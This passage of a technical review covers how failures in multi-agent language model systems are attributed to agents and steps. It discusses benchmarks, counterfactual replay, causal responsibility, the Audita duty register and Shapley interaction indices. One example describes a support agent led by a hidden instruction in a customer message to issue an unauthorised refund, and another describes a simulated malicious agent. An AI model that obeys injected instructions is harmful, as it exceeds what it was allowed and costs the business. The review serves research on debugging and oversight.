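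Some of the disagreement probably comes from missed errors rather than genuine differences of view. The logs from hand-built systems averaged 33 steps, and an expert working alone can overlook an error that a colleague catches. Zhang and colleagues used discussion, which would have removed some of those oversights but also the legitimate disagreements. The figures therefore show that experts' labels are unstable, but not how much of the instability comes from the failures themselves.

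MP-Bench ranks steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model by how well its ranking matches. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. Each model's ranking combined its answers from three analyses of the same log. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from the hand-built system and 0.79 on logs from automatically built ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse at attribution than they are. This is plausible because those benchmarks gave no credit for naming a reasonable but unlisted step. However, the comparison changes both the labels and the scoring method, and partial credit for a ranking is easier to earn than an exact match.

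The larger limitation for interaction failures is that every mark in MP-Bench belongs to one step, taken by one agent. In the ordering example, one expert might mark the forecasts and another might mark the 10% margin. The ranking would list both but not record that each is harmless without the other. It would look the same if either alone were sufficient to cause the failure, or if the experts simply disagreed about the cause.

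### Recording what each agent saw

The second dataset, TraceElephant, gives investigators more evidence but does not change the form of the answer. Who&When logs contain what agents produced but not the full instructions and context each received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that this missing information prevents reliable attribution in at least 21% of Who&When cases. Their dataset has 220 failures from a system that assembles a team for each task, a single agent for software engineering, and Magentic-One. They recorded both the input and the output of each step, and supplied working copies of the systems so that investigators could rerun them.

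The extra information helped considerably. The table shows the accuracy of an attribution agent running on GPT-4o, which was already an old model by then:

| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full traces and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Recorded inputs are especially useful for studying interactions because they show what information an agent had received when it acted. For example, an investigator could see that the forecasting agent's figure came from the order record, not the till. But the labels still consist of one agent and one step.

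Chen and colleagues also define the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and another is supposed to check facts, the decisive step is the checker's failure to catch the error, because the run could still have recovered until then. This definition is an improvement because it accounts for each agent's role, but it works less well when no agent was supposed to catch the problem.

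In the ordering example, the answer depends on which continuations count as possible. If the agents must follow their own rules, which are deterministic, the harm is inevitable from the start, before either agent has done anything unusual, and an investigator would blame the forecasting agent in week 1. If the agents could take any available action, the harm is avoidable until the purchasing agent orders 161 units in week 5, and the investigator would blame the purchasing agent.

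### Is one pointer good enough for debugging?

Developers may not need a complete explanation of a failure, since a tool that points to roughly the right place can save them from reading a hundred steps. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on the Magentic-One logs, the method that reads a whole log at once found the exact step only about 4% of the time, but it came within five steps 43.1% of the time. All three of their methods also agreed with the experts on which agent was most often responsible across the logs. Developers could total a method's answers across many logs to decide which agent to improve first, even if many individual answers were wrong.

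Other researchers have built this more modest aim into their methods. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, first identify the part of the log that contains the failure and only then look for a step. *DoVer* (2025) treats an attribution as a hypothesis and tests it by changing the run. Testing an attribution before changing the system reduces the damage if the attribution is wrong.

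Experiments with a single agent show that one correction can often rescue a failed run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used 62 failures from a simulated online retailer's back office. A diagnosing model read each failed run, chose one step and supplied a replacement action, and the original agent then continued by itself. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points compared with reruns in which the agent repeated its original action at that step. The models together corrected all but five of the 62 failures.

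This is good evidence for the defence, but it concerns one agent, and the researchers left out runs that hit their step limit because one correction cannot fix inefficiency. It also does not support naming the earliest error. *DCFA* (2026) assumes that the best point to repair is the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. In one 44-step run in *ReplayRCA*, however, a later correction worked better than an earlier one. Two models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded. Seven models replaced an email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded.

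A model that only reads the transcript can be much less reliable at locating the mistake. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted software agents from successive points in failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each. That chance did not drop at 66% of the steps that AI judges had labelled as mistakes, so a developer who trusted those labels would usually have investigated a step that made no difference. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the decisive step.

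Rescuing one run does not repair the system. Chen and colleagues observed only three steps after each correction in their reruns, partly because they had found that many failures came from the design of the whole system. Correcting a step in such a system may improve the next steps without making the task succeed. In the ordering example, a three-week check after correcting the forecast in week 5 would look like a complete success, with orders of 110, 121 and 133 units, but the shop would be over the limit again two weeks later.

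Adding up labels over many runs does not solve this problem either. Random labeling errors may cancel out, but always assigning blame to the earliest cause produces the same bias every time. In a pipeline, agents near the start would keep accumulating blame, even if the trouble lay in how later agents interpreted their messages.

Naming one agent can still lead to a working repair by luck. If the tool named the forecasting agent, a developer might make it read the till permanently, which would end the overordering. If it named the purchasing agent, the developer might remove the 10% margin, which would also end the overordering but leave the shop without protection against running out of stock. In either case, the developer would not learn from the tool that the other repair existed. The developer could also leave both agents' rules alone, fill the record with sales from the till, and keep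 the orders in a separate file. A tool that can only name an agent and a step could not suggest this repair, because the fault is in what the record contains.

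## Counterfactual tests: changing one agent's behaviour and rerunning

An investigator can find out what difference an agent made by changing its behaviour, rerunning the system and comparing the outcomes. Researchers call this counterfactual replay when it starts from a recorded run and changes one thing. Rerunning the system gives better evidence than reading a transcript, and it can show that two agents were both necessary for a failure. But the result depends on what the investigator puts in the agent's place and on how the other agents behave in the rerun. Researchers who trained teams of agents by reinforcement learning ran into both problems long before language model agents existed.

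### Credit assignment in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for good results. When a whole team shares one reward, an agent cannot tell whether its own action helped. The difference reward compares what the team received with what it would have received if one agent had acted differently. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it as

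Dᵃ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u⁻ᵃ, cᵃ))

Here r is the team's reward, s is the state of the environment and u is the set of actions the agents took. In the second term, agent a takes a default action cᵃ, while the others' actions, u⁻ᵃ, stay the same. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* called one version of this the "wonderful life utility", because it resembles asking how the world would differ if the agent "had never existed".

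Difference rewards need an extra simulation for every agent, and somebody has to choose the default action. Foerster and colleagues designed COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) to avoid both requirements. During training, a neural network known as the critic learns to estimate Q, the total future reward to expect after a given set of actions. COMA then calculates an advantage for each agent:

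Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σᵥ πᵃ(v | hᵃ) Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, v))

The sum covers every action v the agent could have taken, each weighted by the probability πᵃ that the agent would take it given its history hᵃ. A positive advantage means the action was better than the agent's own average, so training makes that action more likely. In test battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit saw only its surroundings and chose its own actions, teams trained with COMA did better on average than teams trained with similar methods.

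These formulas were designed to improve behaviour, and a signal that works well for training does not establish blame. Training needs only the direction of improvement. The second term of the difference reward does not depend on what agent a did, so any action that raises Dᵃ also raises the team's reward, whatever the default. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* therefore lets designers choose the default. An investigator needs the size of Dᵃ, which changes with the default. In the ordering example, the purchasing agent's default is to add no margin, which prevents the harm. If the default were a 5% margin, the shop would still discard more than 50 units in week 9, and the agent would seem to have made no difference.

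COMA doesn't need a default action because it compares an agent's action with the agent's own usual behaviour, but this comparison is even less suitable for assigning blame. An agent that always takes the same action in a given situation has an advantage of exactly zero, however harmful the action is. Both agents in the ordering example follow fixed rules, so COMA would give both zero.

The other difficulty is that both formulas hold the other agents fixed. In the ordering example, let the outcome be 1 if the harm occurs within ten weeks and 0 otherwise. If the purchasing agent keeps its 10% margin, switching the forecasting agent to its baseline changes the outcome from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. If the purchasing agent is already at its baseline, the outcome is 0 either way, so the forecasting agent has no effect. The same is true with the agents swapped. Both answers are correct, because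 each agent's effect depends on what the other does.

The figures above hold the other agent's rule fixed and let it respond to whatever it receives. A replay tool might instead hold the other agent's recorded messages fixed. Suppose it plays back the purchasing agent's recorded orders while the forecasting agent reads the till. The orders still climb to 161 in week 5, so the forecasting agent seems to have no effect. If the tool plays back the recorded forecasts and removes the purchasing agent's margin, the order reaches 161 a week later, and that agent also seems to have no effect. Either change would have prevented the harm in a working system, but the replay doesn't show this because it removes the feedback loop that the investigator is trying to study.

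*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes C3, a newer method for language model agents that fixes the history only up to the decision under study. C3 then samples different messages or actions for one agent and measures their effects on the rest of the run.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay applies the same idea to the recorded steps of a language model agent. It can change a step by drawing the action again from the same model, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history, or switching to another model from that step on.

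Attribution is based on resampling, which means drawing an action again. A language model's actions are partly random, so a second draw may give a different action. The tool keeps every earlier step as recorded, resamples one step and lets the agent continue from there. It repeats this many times, compares the failure rate of the reruns with the original outcome, and reports the result with a confidence interval.

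Resampling can make any step before the decision that caused a failure appear to matter. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a customer's message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Resampling the lookup may prevent the refund, although the lookup was harmless, because the agent then decides again whether to issue it.

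Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. Trying again after that step no longer prevents the failure. In the refund case, the rule selects the decision to refund, not the harmless lookup before it or the tool call that carried it out.

The rule works well when one decision settles the outcome, but not when two steps are both necessary for it. Shah tested this with an artificial model of three steps in which the run fails only if the first two both go wrong. The tool's Shapley estimator, which averages a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps, gave the two causes 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step about 0. The unrounded values add up to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91.

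The true total is 1 − q², where q is the chance that a resampled step goes wrong, so q must have been 0.3. Under the single-step method, resampling the first step also resamples the second, so the failure rate should fall from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the second step should lower the rate to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.61, far more than the true total of 0.91, and Shah observed such double-counting. Although both steps played the same part in the failure, the point-of-commitment rule would select the second, whereas the definition by Zhang and colleagues would select the first.

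The test shows that the Shapley estimator can recover a known interaction, but it is small, uses invented probabilities and involves no language model. The tool also models one agent's sequence of decisions, not several agents responding to each other. Resampling would reveal nothing in the ordering example because both agents would repeat the same actions. An investigator would have to choose a replacement for an agent's rule and use it for the whole run.

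### Checking that a rerun is valid

A rerun is informative only if the restored system behaves like the one that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and let a fixed program, with no language model, continue from each. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

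The saved states had left out the current position in the random number sequence that decided when tools failed. Once the researchers saved this too, every restored run matched the original. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the error, and so would comparing only the final grades, which were the same throughout. Systems with several agents have more to restore, including messages sent but not yet read. The checkout experiment in *Worse Together* showed that when a message arrives can change the result.

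Agents may also succeed on a second attempt by chance. When Canale and Soulis picked random steps in failed runs, repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. An investigator who corrected a step and saw the run succeed could easily credit the correction with a success that would have happened anyway. Corrections can also do harm. In one run, a diagnosing model changed the amount of a refund, and all five continuations failed. When the agent repeated its original refund at that step, three of five succeeded.

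Some tools do not rerun every case. *CausalFlow* (2026) tests its proposed repairs by running them on programming and mathematics tasks, but for web browsing a language model predicts the outcome from the edited trace. This prediction has the same weakness as any other judgement from a transcript. Actions with real consequences are difficult for every replay method, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools.

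### Actual causation and degree of responsibility

Even with a perfect rerun, we need to define what counts as a cause. The simplest definition is the "but-for" test used in law, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw doesn't count as a cause under the test, even though her rock broke the bottle.

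The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. It describes a situation by variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. In the version given by Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, a set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
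2. There is some set of other variables, W, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been different and W had kept its actual values. W can be empty.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no choice of fixed facts makes the outcome depend on it.

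Halpern's definition also distinguishes two kinds of joint cause. If a forest fire needs both lightning and a dropped match, each is a cause by itself. If either would have been enough, only the pair is a cause. In the previous section's example, where two agents each leaked the same file, the search for one decisive error failed, but Halpern's definition counts both leaks as parts of the cause.

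Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before the result depended on any other single vote, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, the result already depends on each of the six winning votes, so each has degree 1. These degrees are therefore not shares of a total. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions, which matter for moral responsibility.

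In the ordering example, the harm required both agents' rules, so each rule is a cause with degree 1. This improves on naming one agent, but it depends on treating each rule as a single variable that stays the same for ten weeks.

The investigator can instead treat each agent's action in each week as a separate variable. This represents the feedback as a sequence, which is necessary because Halpern's definition does not cover models in which variables affect each other in a circle. As the previous section showed, no single weekly correction prevents the harm. Two corrected forecasts can prevent it, for example in weeks 5 and 9, so the forecasting agent's actions have a degree of 1/2. A correction by the purchasing agent becomes critical only after at least two other corrections, so its actions have a degree of 1/3. For example, a corrected forecast in week 5 together with orders without a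 margin in weeks 9 and 10 prevents the harm.

The forecasting agent now appears more responsible, although the system has not changed. Halpern concedes that there may be no convincing argument that any definition of causation is the "right" one, and that one can only show it to be useful. The choice of variables therefore belongs in an investigator's finding.

### Audita

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine these definitions with a register of duties. They focus on factories and warehouses where AI agents command robots, and the operator, vendors and insurer may dispute who was responsible for an accident. They call anyone or anything that can issue a command a "principal", including agents, robot controllers and human supervisors.

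Each message in Audita carries its sender's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on and its intended effect. After an accident, Audita first discards commands whose effects never contributed to the harm. It then searches for causes under Halpern's definition and grades each as 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of events in the cause and |W| is the number of other variables that had to stay fixed. A principal receives the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. Audita reruns the system without each proposed cause and reports only the causes that the rerun confirms.

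The last stage checks each principal's actions against its registered duties. A missing action, such as a halt command that a supervisor never sent, can count as a cause if a duty required it. Audita classes a principal as culpable only if it breached a duty and contributed to the harm. It classes a principal that contributed without breaching a duty as involved.

Du and Chen first tested this on a team that solved school mathematics problems. It had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined their answers, and a verifier, all running on Qwen2.5-72B, an old model by 2026. They introduced faults and collected three sets of failures. By their analysis, the solver and the aggregator were joint causes in 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 failures. They give the range as 95–98%, but 43 of 47 is 91%.

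These figures are a strong argument against labels that name one agent, but they do not show that interaction failures are common. A solver usually made a mistake, and the aggregator could have kept it out of the final answer by carrying out its assigned duty. Du and Chen explain that an agent with such a duty becomes a joint cause of nearly every failure the duty would have prevented. If the aggregator had not been given that duty, many of the same failures would have had only one cause.

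The researchers then compared each method's responsibility scores with their reference answers. Lower errors are better:

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without access to correct answers | 0.159 |

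A second test used CulpaBench, a purpose-built set of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents based partly on 42 public accident records. In 300 cases, an outside event caused the harm and no principal was responsible. Audita named nobody in any of them. Language model judges named someone in every run, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". Newer models might do better, but a method that cannot recognise when an accident has no culprit is unsuitable for interaction failures.

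Audita's own perfect score is less informative because no principal's message led to the harm in these cases, so the signed record already contained the answer. Interaction failures are harder to attribute because the agents' actions do lead to the harm. Another pair of CulpaBench cases better shows the value of the extra evidence. In both versions, two commands were each sufficient to cause an accident, but in one a safety lock had stopped the second command from taking effect. Audita distinguished the two versions every time, while any method that reads only transcripts had to give the same answer to both and be wrong about one, because the transcripts were identical.

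The exact search becomes expensive as more commands interact. It took about one second with 8 candidate causes and about a minute with 14.

### Restating an interaction failure as a breach of duty

Audita raises the objection that every supposed interaction failure may be somebody's breach of duty, and that it seems to have no culprit only because nobody wrote the duty down.

Du and Chen describe 74 simulated accidents in which a robot started moving during maintenance and struck a worker. Every command complied with its sender's duties, so the accidents could be mistaken for interaction failures. But someone should have sent a halt before the worker entered, and Audita identified that omission every time. The method that changes one step at a time always attributed the accident to the innocent agent whose command moved the robot. Audita's duty-based answer is better here because the duty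 to send a halt existed before the accident, and fulfilling it would have prevented the harm.

The ordering example has no such duty. An investigator could add one that requires the purchasing agent to compare its orders with sales at the till, and Audita would then find that agent culpable. The investigator could just as easily require the forecasting agent to check that the record contains sales, and Audita would find the forecasting agent culpable instead, although the causes are the same. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must always include its standard.

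One of their proofs shows that Audita can never find a principal culpable if its recorded conduct met its registered duties. If the registered duties are the same as the agents' specifications, Audita must therefore find nobody culpable for an interaction failure. It can identify a culprit only if someone adds a duty that the specifications did not contain. Adding one may be a sensible way to prevent future failures, but it does not show that an agent broke a rule in the failure being examined.

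The benchmark results do not settle the matter either, because the reference answers use Audita's own definitions of cause and duty. Without its duties, Audita did no better on the mathematics failures than the method that changes one step at a time, so much of its lead comes from considering duties in a test that scores them. The researchers calculated CulpaBench's reference answers with a separately written program, which protects against programming errors but not against disputed definitions. On Who&When, which other researchers labelled, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3–51.1% for language model judges. That test did not allow reruns, so it provides little evidence about Audita's main method, and it does not independently support the duty-based scores.

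Even with the right duties, Audita's verdict is a list of principals. In the ordering example, it would ideally report that both agents were involved with degree 1 and that neither breached a duty. This is accurate, and much better than blaming one of them. However, when one agent in an ordinary chain makes an error and the others pass it on, they each receive degree 1 too. Audita can mark the agents that merely relayed a message, but it has no entry for the connection between two agents.

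In one of Du and Chen's simulated attacks, a malicious agent issued a harmful command only if it had received a routine message from another agent. This made the innocent sender a but-for cause, with degree 1, though Audita correctly found that it had committed no breach. The sender's degree came entirely from how the malicious agent reacted to the message, but the verdict records it as a fact about the sender.

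Audita may also miss the connection altogether, because it covers only influence that passes through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel, about 0.16 of the responsibility became invisible, although this did not cause Audita to blame anyone wrongly. In the ordering example, half of the loop runs through the shop's order record, so that half is missing from the evidence unless the developers log every read and write of the record as a message.

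## Shapley values and interaction indices for pairs of agents

Audita has no entry for a pair of agents, and an interaction index supplies one. It measures how far the joint effect of two or more agents departs from the sum of their separate effects. The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. For a pair, the index compares the outcomes with both agents, with each alone, and with neither, so changing one agent at a time does not provide enough evidence to calculate it.

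### Value functions

A value function v assigns a number to every group of agents. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of trained teams, defines v(S) as the outcome when the agents in group S behave normally and all others follow a baseline behaviour. A system of n agents has 2ⁿ groups, including the full team, N, and the empty group, ∅, in which every agent follows its baseline.

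The table of four combinations in the first section gives the value function v for the ordering example. Let F be the forecasting agent and P the purchasing agent, and count harm as 1 and no harm as 0, as before. Then v(∅) = v({F}) = v({P}) = 0 and v({F, P}) = 1.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's result among its members. Suppose all the agents start at their baselines and switch to their normal behaviour one at a time, in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome at the moment it switches:

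φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that does not contain agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in the group. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the agents in S switched before agent i did.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the agents' values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole difference the team made.
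- **Symmetry:** two agents that make the same difference to every group receive the same value.
- **Null player:** an agent that never makes a difference receives 0.
- **Additivity:** if the outcome is the sum of two other outcomes, an agent's value is the sum of its values for those two.

In the ordering example, the first agent to switch changes nothing, and the second changes the outcome from 0 to 1. Each agent is second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. These shares add up to the harm that occurred, unlike the degrees of responsibility in the previous section, which were 1 for each agent. In Shah's test, two jointly necessary steps similarly received nearly equal shares.

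Equal shares can also arise in other ways. If two agents each cause half of a loss, whatever the other does, each adds 1/2 whenever it switches, so its Shapley value is 1/2. The two agents that each emailed the same confidential file to an outsider also get 1/2 each, because the first to switch causes the leak and the second adds nothing. An investigator who saw only the shares could not distinguish these cases from the ordering example. This is because the efficiency axiom requires the rule to divide the whole outcome among individual agents, including any part that exists only because of a combination.

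### The pair index

For two agents, the interaction index is the effect of both together, minus the effect of each alone:

v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

This quantity is known as a second difference. It separates the three cases:

| Case | First agent alone | Second agent alone | Both | Shapley values | Pair index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering example | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| Independent halves | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
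| Same file leaked twice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |

The difference affects how much repairing one agent helps. In the ordering example, returning either agent to its baseline removes all of the harm. In the example with independent halves, it removes half. In the leaked file example, it removes none unless the other agent is corrected too.

When there are more than two agents, the second difference can depend on what the rest are doing. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens dealt with this in 1999 by averaging over every group S that contains neither member of the pair. Their Shapley interaction index is

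I(i, j) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ(S)

where Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S). The weights come from treating the pair as a single unit that joins the other agents in random order.

The sign of the index depends on what v measures. If the investigator records success as 1 and harm as 0, the second difference for the two ordering agents is −1 instead of 1. A positive index means that two agents need each other to produce the outcome that v measures, so the reader has to know whether that outcome is good or bad.

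### Three agents and a shared account

The averaging in Shapley values can hide an interaction completely. Suppose three purchasing agents share an account that holds $1,000. Each is allowed to spend $600 and does, while its baseline is to spend nothing. The harm is an overdraft, which happens if any two of them buy. By symmetry, each agent's Shapley value is 1/3.

The second difference for any pair depends on the third agent:

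| Third agent | Both buy | Only the first buys | Only the second buys | Neither buys | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the third agent is inactive, the other two can overdraw the account only together. If it is active, either of the other two is enough, and adding the second changes nothing. The Shapley interaction index gives these opposite effects a weight of 1/2 each, so they cancel and every pair's index is 0. A developer who saw three zeros might conclude that the agents do not interact, although none of them could overdraw the account alone.

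The Shapley–Taylor index, which Mukund Sundararajan, Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal introduced in 2020, gives a different answer. Here agents join one at a time in random order, and the index uses the second difference for the group that was active before either member of the pair joined:

J(i, j) = (2/n) Σ_S Δᵢⱼ(S) / C(n − 1, |S|)

C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| agents from n − 1. The third agent joins before both others in one-third of the orders, so each pair's index is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3. When the analysis stops at pairs, this index assigns each agent only the harm it adds by itself, v({i}) − v(∅), which is 0 for all three. The values for the agents and pairs sum to 1, the total harm.

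Both results are correct. The two indices give different weights to the same differences, and the choice of index changes the finding from "no pair interacts" to "all of the harm comes from pairs". The Shapley–Taylor result fits the account better, but it is also an average over situations in which the interaction has opposite signs.

An investigator can avoid being misled by also calculating a three-way term, which game theorists call a Harsanyi dividend. It is the value of the full team, minus the values of the pairs, plus the values of the single agents, minus the value of the empty group, which here gives 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2. A large three-way dividend alongside pair indices of 0 is a sign that something cancelled out. With so few agents, though, it is simplest to publish the outcome for every group.

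### Exact results from agent systems

The most complete set of outcomes concerns the parts of a single agent. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested every combination of five components that developers commonly add to a language model: planning instructions, tools, a working memory, instructions to reason in steps, and a prompt to reflect on the result. Liu ran the 32 combinations on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, is small and old by current standards. Scores run from 0 to 1.

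The bare model scored 0.047 and the agent with all five components scored 0.210. The Shapley values divide the difference as follows:

| Component | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.029 |

Planning reduced the score on average, and tools accounted for more than the whole gain. But these are averages, and a component's effect depended strongly on which others were present. Adding either reasoning or reflection to an agent that had only tools lowered its score by about 0.07, while adding both lowered it by only 0.013.

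Liu does not report the Shapley interaction index for reasoning and reflection, but it comes to about 0.02 when calculated from the 32 scores. This index is an average of second differences that range from −0.05, when the agent has no other components, to +0.15, when it also has planning and tools. The problem with the shared account therefore also appears in measured data, where a pair index near zero can hide a combination that matters.

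Liu instead concludes that the effects are mostly additive. A statistical model with no interaction terms explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. Adding a term for each pair raised this to 93.7% but made the model worse at predicting scores left out of the fit. This is weak evidence against interactions. Combinations with tools averaged 0.204 and those without averaged 0.043, so a model can explain most of the variation with little more than the presence of tools. The tool instructions also told the agent how to submit an answer, which put combinations without tools at a further disadvantage. In addition, 32 scores are too few to estimate ten pair terms well.

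Wu and Yang (2026), in *Det-MASO*, calculated exact pair indices for five separate agents. These are small neural networks, not language models, and each specialises in one kind of stock market, such as a calm rise or a crash. For every group of agents, they combined the members' scores for each stock and measured how well the result ranked the stocks by their later returns. The strongest interaction, between the specialists in calm rises and crashes, was positive. The paper gives the sign of this index but not its size, and gives no numbers for the other nine pairs.

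A positive index here means that two agents' predictions complement each other. It does not show that either agent influenced the other, because the networks exchange no information while making predictions. For the same reason, Wu and Yang could evaluate all 32 groups by leaving some of the scores out of the combination, without running the agents again. Agents that respond to one another would have to be run again for each group.

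### A score with the opposite sign

Weinberg measures pairs with a "synergy score". Let Y be the result of the full team, Y₋ᵢ the result when agent i follows its baseline, and Y₋ᵢⱼ the result when both i and j do. An agent's individual effect is Y − Y₋ᵢ. The synergy score subtracts the two individual effects from the joint one:

σᵢⱼ = (Y − Y₋ᵢⱼ) − (Y − Y₋ᵢ) − (Y − Y₋ⱼ) = −(Y − Y₋ᵢ − Y₋ⱼ + Y₋ᵢⱼ)

The expression in the last bracket is the standard second difference with the rest of the team active, so the synergy score has the opposite sign. If two agents can complete a task only together, withdrawing either one loses the whole result, so each individual effect is 1 and the joint effect is also 1. The synergy score is then 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and Weinberg labels negative scores "interference, redundancy". Two agents that could each do the task alone would score +1, which Weinberg labels "cooperation,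 complementarity".

The error occurs because each agent's measured effect already includes what the agent contributes in combination with its partner, so the formula subtracts the joint part twice. Subtracting each agent's effect when it acts alone would give the usual sign.

Weinberg reports scores of 0.15 for two agents crossing a grid, between 0.28 and 0.34 for three agents spreading out to cover landmarks, and −0.87 for two predators chasing prey. If the software follows the printed formula, the labels on all of these scores are reversed. The numbers are also doubtful. For the grid task, the published joint effect is 10.20 and the individual effects add up to 10.00, which would give a score of 0.20 instead of 0.15. The method also generates a plain-language explanation of whether two agents cooperate or interfere, and someone who relied on it could separate two agents that need each other.

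### Pairs of language models

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied pairs of language models that had to talk to each other. They used 32 puzzles, such as finding a route through a maze, that a single model could usually solve. Each puzzle came in two halves, and two agents received one half each and exchanged messages until they agreed on an answer. In the mixed pairs, a strong model worked with the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano. The researchers published each model's own score, the pair's score and the Shapley values, from which the pair index follows. Two numbers in a cell are for the two orders in which the agents could take their places:

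| Strong model | Its own score | GPT-4.1-nano's own score | Pair's score | Pair index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.352 | 0.731, 0.732 | −0.49, −0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.352 | 0.706, 0.756 | −0.58, −0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.352 | 0.728, 0.718 | −0.43, −0.44 |

These indices would be negative however well the agents worked together, so their sign is not evidence of interference. In every row, the two models' individual scores add up to more than 1, but no pair can score above 1, so even a perfect pair would have an index between −0.15 and −0.28. The index will show redundancy whenever two agents each do well alone on a task with a maximum score.

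The value function also compares scores from different situations. Sun and colleagues describe a model's own score in one place as the average for two copies of it working together, and in another as the score of one agent that has the whole puzzle. Under either description, forming the mixed pair does more than add a second agent to the first. It is simpler and more informative to compare each pair with its stronger member's own score. Each pair scored between 0.07 and 0.23 lower, so working with the weaker partner did lower the score, though by less than the index suggests.

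### What it means to remove an agent

A value function must assign an outcome to groups that leave out some agents, so the analyst has to decide what replaces the missing agents' behaviour. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) treats this as a modelling decision that defines the game being analysed. Every index computed from that game therefore depends on the decision.

If the purchasing agent's baseline is a 5% margin, the harm in the ordering example still occurs, as the previous section noted, so v({F}) becomes 1. The other three values stay the same. The Shapley values change from 1/2 for each agent to 1 for the forecasting agent and 0 for the purchasing agent, and the pair index falls from 1 to 0. The failure now appears to come from the forecasting agent alone, with no interaction, even though the system's behavior has not changed.

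Published methods differ widely in what they substitute for a removed agent or action. Weinberg replaces an agent with one that acts at random, which improved the result of one predator–prey team from 0 to 8.33. The method therefore assigned the replaced predator a large negative effect, but this shows only that it did worse than random movement. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analyses crashes and other disasters in simulated economies, markets and social networks. It treats each action at each time step as a separate player and replaces removed actions with safe ones chosen by experts. Safe actions are a more sensible reference for studying harm, although the result then depends on the experts' judgement.

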